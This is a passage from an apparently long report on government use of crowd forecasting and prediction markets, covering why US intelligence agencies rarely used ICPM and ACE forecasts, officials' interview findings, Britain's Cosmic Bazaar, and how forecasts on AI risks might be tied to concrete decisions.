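The median is harder to manipulate than the average. In the earlier example, five company employees lowered the average of a 25-person poll from 40% to about 32%, but the median would have stayed at 40%. The dishonest group would need to outnumber the honest one to control the median, though a few extra low forecasts would shift it if honest forecasters disagreed widely. Participants can also influence one another through their written reasons, which Rasooly and Rozzi call "manipulation through buzz" when it happens in markets. A persuasive comment from someone who seems to understand the technology might change more forecasts than five false accounts would.

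An agency could keep AI companies' employees in a poll, ask all participants to declare their employers and financial interests, and calculate separate forecasts for company staff and everyone else. A large gap might mean that the staff have inside information or that their interests are skewing their forecasts. No forecasting formula can replace the company's test results, so the agency could then ask for them.

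## Why agencies used or ignored the forecasts

US intelligence agencies rarely cited the forecasts from their own experiments. One official told Samotin and colleagues that prices from the agencies' classified prediction market, the ICPM, had appeared in perhaps 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports in ten years, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. ACE's polls had even less influence. Agencies used the Good Judgment Project's training materials to teach analysts, but none of the officials they interviewed knew of any attempt to put the poll forecasts into a finished report.

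### How the market lost its home

IARPA develops new methods for other agencies to adopt, so the ICPM needed another agency to run it and get its prices into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took on the job but later handed it back. According to one interviewee, IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate. The funding expired in 2020, probably not because of poor accuracy, since the market had done better than written intelligence reports in the main comparison between them.

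Promising research projects often fail to become permanent programmes. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, a white paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) use the US defence term "valley of death" for the gap between a working prototype and a permanent programme. Buyers want a more mature system than researchers have the money to build. Ciocca and colleagues add that some forecasting programmes advanced the science without a clear idea of who would use the results. Better forecasts are also harder to demonstrate than hardware such as a stealth aircraft.

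Citation may also have been a minor obstacle. US intelligence reports have to document where their inferences come from, and one interviewee thought analysts might have used the ICPM more if its prices had been easier to cite. A market price can change several times a day, so a citation would need at least the date and the exact wording of the question.

### What the officials blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022, mainly to learn how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage. The interviewees had held jobs ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the answers under five explanations taken from earlier studies of technology, risk and bureaucracy, and an answer could fall under several of them.

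| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Number of people | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | 14 | Decision-makers can't act on a probability |
| Perceived accuracy | 48% | 12 | Analysts and officials don't know how good the forecasts are |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 | Analysts are too busy to try a new system |
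| Lack of transparency | 8% | 2 | People distrust methods they don't know |

Some interviewees thought crowd forecasting could harm an analyst's career. It gives a junior analyst's forecast as much weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have spent decades becoming the recognised expert on a country. It also creates a record of who was wrong, and one interviewee could see why middle managers would be "very apprehensive" about that.

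Officials were unaware of the forecasts' accuracy partly because the evidence came late. Tetlock's *Superforecasting* came out in 2015, halfway through the market's life, and Stastny and Lehner did not publish their comparison of the market with written reports until 2018. A former analyst admitted to having no idea that the market was valuable and assuming its users were bored people without real jobs. Cautious officials still have some reason for doubt. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, finds strong evidence that certain tools work but calls much of the research immature.

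The exact percentages don't mean much. Only three people separate the most common explanation from the third. Even if the 25 interviewees had been a random sample of officials, a result of 60% would be compatible with a true figure of about 40% to 80%. But the researchers found them through earlier forecasting projects, academic contacts and recommendations. All of them already knew about crowd forecasting, so they probably liked it more than most officials do. The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is too large to be chance, but the interviews only record what people believed caused the failure, and they may have been wrong.

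### Champions and mandates

Samotin and colleagues conclude that the most basic problem was policymakers' lack of interest, because analysts would have had a reason to use the forecasts if senior people had asked for them. Many interviewees wanted a "champion" for the forecasts, preferably someone who controls a budget. One suggested getting a few crowd forecasts into the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary agencies prepare for the president, so that other offices would want the same exposure. Another thought a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

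Relying on a champion is risky because senior officials leave their posts. A champion can also harm a project. John Poindexter was a powerful supporter of the Policy Analysis Market, but his reputation made it easier to attack.

A rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them would last longer, and 60% of interviewees favoured one when the researchers asked. One said that people in government produce only what the law makes them produce. Others expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality or to resent the whole system. Because the rule would certainly increase the number of citations, an agency could then learn very little from them about whether anyone found the forecasts useful.

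### Whether officials need the reasons

Only two of the 25 interviewees blamed a lack of transparency. Ciocca and colleagues give it much more weight, arguing that senior officials are less likely to trust a crowd forecast if they don't know the reasoning behind it. They recommend presenting the forecasters' arguments along with the number. One official they interviewed wanted to see the evidence on both sides, including whatever was "dampening the likelihood". Another wanted to know who had answered, why they had been chosen and who had written the question.

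These two papers probably don't provide independent evidence. Horowitz co-wrote both, each reports 25 interviews, and some of the quotations are almost identical. Their findings seem to differ mainly because the papers use different answers. When interviewers asked how to keep a programme alive, hardly anyone mentioned transparency, but when they asked what information should accompany a forecast, most people wanted to know about the method and several about the forecasters. Another complaint was that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, which Samotin and colleagues discuss under lack of interest rather than transparency. The 8% figure therefore looks too low.

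Stastny and Lehner's study gives some indirect support for including reasons with a forecast, since their readers seemed to learn more from a report's explanation than from its conclusion. A market price alone gives no explanation. The later prediction polls did collect explanations, but an official won't read several hundred comments, so someone has to summarize the main arguments for a higher and a lower forecast.

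### When a probability is worth having

Most of the officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to words. Asked what "moderately likely" means, they mostly answered between 50% and 75%, with an average of 56%. American analytic standards leave similar room for interpretation, defining "likely" as anything from 55% to 80%. Yet more than half of the interviewees in Samotin and colleagues' paper said, in one way or another, that decision-makers had little use for probabilities. One said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

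Both views can be right. A probability is clearer as a percentage than in words, but even a clear forecast is useless to someone whose decision does not depend on it.

Suppose an agency can spend $10 million to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and the preparations would prevent a $50 million loss if the attacks came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of attacks is above 20%. The agency thinks the chance is 30%, so it plans to prepare. It then orders a crowd forecast, which it expects to be either 15% or 45%, with equal probability. It would cancel the preparations only if the forecast were 15%, saving $10 million and accepting an expected loss of $7.5 million, which would leave it $2.5 million better off. The forecast is therefore worth $1.25 million on average. If the forecast could only be 25% or 35%, the agency would prepare either way, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast would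 be worth nothing.

So the official who saw no difference between 20% and 40% may have been right about most of the questions on the platform. Another interviewee complained that forecasting enthusiasts had focused on what they could measure and had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Suggested remedies included taking questions from the National Security Strategy and letting policymakers submit their own. Ciocca and colleagues support the second idea but want editors to check the wording.

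Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probability influenced the choices of national security professionals. People can evidently use such numbers when a researcher gives them a suitable decision to make.

### What technology agencies wanted

Officials other than intelligence analysts were also potential users of the forecasts. In 2016 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, studied the demand for technology forecasts for IARPA. The resulting report, *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), draws on interviews with staff at 11 offices, including the CIA's science directorate, the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, and several bodies that fund research.

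The staff mostly wanted help keeping up with existing technology. They had too much to read, and some fields moved faster than they could follow. They asked for tools that would summarise a field, identify its leading researchers or track a technology as its name changed between the laboratory and the market. Relatively few wanted predictions. Two, from a health research agency and a biomedical engineering institute, were interested in something like a prediction market.

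That preference makes sense for AI too. Someone who doesn't know what current models can do will struggle to interpret a forecast of what they will do next. Even the enthusiasts who forecast AI companies' 2025 revenue were wrong partly because they started from an old figure.

A Commerce Department official suggested an alert that would go off when an indicator passed a level chosen in advance. Analysts would first decide which future they were worried about, then choose indicators that it was coming. For AI, an export-control office might ask for an alert when a Chinese company trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such alerts don't require probabilities, although a crowd forecast could be one of the indicators.

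The offices also needed different things depending on how far ahead they looked:

| Years ahead | Typical use |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Responding to technology that is nearly ready, for instance by controlling its export |
| 5–20 | Choosing which research to fund |
| 20–30 | Planning infrastructure and long-term strategy |

Sylak-Glassman and colleagues thought prediction markets would suit the shortest of these periods best, because results for the others take too long to arrive. This would make crowd forecasts more useful to an export-control office than to an agency planning power stations for data centres in the 2040s.

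None of the decision-makers in these offices worked closely with a forecasting tool. An analyst interpreted the output, which sometimes went to a junior decision-maker before reaching a senior one. After passing through three people, a forecast of 35% may well be reported as "a real possibility". Even when an agency produced its own forecasts, staff saw them as a way to stay aware of developments rather than as a specific input to a decision.

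Trust was a bigger issue in these interviews than in the later ones. Nearly everyone relied heavily on specialists they knew, and one person said that nobody can question a computer model or hold it responsible for a bad decision. Analysts felt they risked their own credibility whenever they took information to a superior. They also couldn't say how accurate a new tool would have to be, because they had no measure of how accurate their existing methods were.

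The study has similar limits to the later one. The researchers started with a network of people who already monitored technology and asked them to suggest others. The interviews were mostly about automated tools, so some of the distrust may not apply to forecasts made by people. They also took place years before AI models could summarise many technical papers in minutes. The same offices might be more interested in forecasts now that software can do much of the tracking, or the software might only give them more summaries to read.

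### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain's tournament for officials is the usual example of success. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a model for the United States, praising the range and anonymity of its forecasters. The site ranks forecasters by accuracy but gives them no material reward, and anonymity may make them less afraid of being seen to be wrong.

Cosmic Bazaar also had an institutional home of a kind the ICPM lacked. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the British government's lead on standards of intelligence analysis, runs it. Participants use only public information, so officials from outside the intelligence agencies can join.

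Cosmic Bazaar has attracted less participation than its reputation suggests. The Economist counted just over 10,000 forecasts in the first year, from 1,300 people, of whom about 200 were active in a typical month. By November 2021 the total had reached 19,000, according to Ciocca and colleagues. That is about 12,000 a year, whereas the ICPM averaged 19,000 a year over its life and still had almost no effect on intelligence reports. A tournament can therefore be popular with officials even if nobody uses its forecasts. There is no public count of the British reports that have cited Cosmic Bazaar or of the decisions it has changed.

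There is little public information about Cosmic Bazaar since its 2023 exchange of questions with INFER, and it is unclear whether the tournament is still running.

Its apparent success made Americans optimistic. The officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave an average chance of 74% that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. INFER's public site was then meant to be the first of three, with a second for civilian agencies and a third for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The public site later moved to RAND and has since closed. It is hard to say whether the officials were right, because the interviewers never defined "adopted". A site that ran for a few years with government clients might count, or it might be another example of the failure they were trying to avoid.

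### Scenarios and risk ratings in AI policy

Recent British work on AI relies on tools that officials already know. In July 2026 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapidly accelerating progress. Officials are supposed to check how a policy would perform in each scenario.

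A scenario describes a possible future without necessarily giving its probability. Leaving out the probability avoids arguments about the number, and some policies will look good in all five scenarios. To judge the other policies, officials need at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is. For example, a licensing scheme might work well if AI progress is slow but badly if it is fast.

Crowd forecasts could be combined with scenario planning, as Foretell tried to do when it tied measurable questions to three scenarios for AI and US–China relations. The RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) proposes this sort of combination for intelligence work generally. Forecasting would be added to the structured techniques that analysts already use, without replacing any of them. These techniques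 include scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which people challenge a plan by thinking like an opponent.

The way of working that Stebbins and colleagues offer is a sensible response to the problems that interviewees described. Analysts would not have to accept that a crowd knows better than they do, and agencies would not have to adopt an unfamiliar product. But forecasts could become easy to ignore if they end up as an extra box beside a scenario. Agencies will have to try the approach before anyone knows whether it changes much.

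Another possible user is AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. According to an undated job advert, the holder of a senior post there would develop an AI Risk Matrix for the whole of government and make sure it becomes "a cornerstone product" for AI policy. The same person would lead a team on situational awareness, which is close to what American technology offices were asking for in 2016. Risk matrices usually rate each danger by its likelihood and impact. If this one does too, a crowd could estimate the likelihoods, and AISI would have an obvious use for the results. But the advert only describes what AISI hopes the matrix will become, and even if every department cited it, it might not change what they do.

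### From a citation to a changed decision

Citations are easy to count, but they can overstate or understate a forecast's influence. An analyst may quote a forecast because it supports a conclusion they had already reached. A minister might see a forecast, change their mind and never mention it in writing.

The interview studies suggest that four things would make a forecast more likely to affect a decision. Suppose a cybersecurity agency needs nine months to recruit and vet extra staff to deal with attacks run by AI.

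It should start by naming the forecast's users. These would be the head of incident response, who can approve the recruitment, and the analyst who will brief them. Both should help write the question, because a forecast that means nothing to the analyst won't reach the head.

The question should be about something that would make the new staff necessary. The agency might ask whether a government tester will report, by the end of 2028, that a public AI model has broken into a realistic company network without human help. A question about the number of AI models on the market might be easier to score, but it wouldn't help the agency decide whether to recruit. The agency would also need the answer at least nine months before the staff had to be in place.

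A forecast should come with reasons. Half a page might be enough to give the best arguments for a higher and a lower number, describe who the forecasters were, and note how accurate they have been before. One policymaker told Ciocca and colleagues that percentages should be rounded to the nearest five so they don't look too precise. Others wanted to see how a forecast had changed over time and to know when the next update was due.

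Finally, the head should agree in advance what number would trigger recruitment, such as 30%. Without that commitment, the head could easily see a forecast of 35% and decide that 40% would have been worrying. A forecast that drifts between 29% and 31% could make the agency start and stop recruiting every week, so it might start at 30% and stop only if the forecast fell below 20%. It should probably keep both numbers private, because an AI company that knew them would know exactly how far it had to push the forecast. The head could still overrule the threshold, but would have to write down why.

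| Requirement | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| A named user | Officials' opinions, and the failure of programmes that lacked one |
| A question tied to a decision | Officials' opinions |
| Reasons beside the number | Officials' opinions, and indirect evidence from readers of intelligence reports |
| A threshold agreed in advance | One official's suggestion of automatic alerts |

None of the interview studies tested any of these experimentally, though doing so would be fairly cheap. Recording officials' plans beforehand, as RAND could have done, would be a start, but people also change their plans for other reasons. To account for that, an agency could take 60 routine decisions, ask the official responsible for each to write down a provisional choice, and then provide forecasts for 30 of them, picked at random. If officials changed their minds in ten of the cases with a forecast and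 four of those without, the forecasts might have changed about six decisions. A difference of that size could still be due to chance, so the agency would want to repeat the experiment with more decisions. It would also have to wait to learn how the choices turned out, because a forecast can lead an official to make a worse choice.
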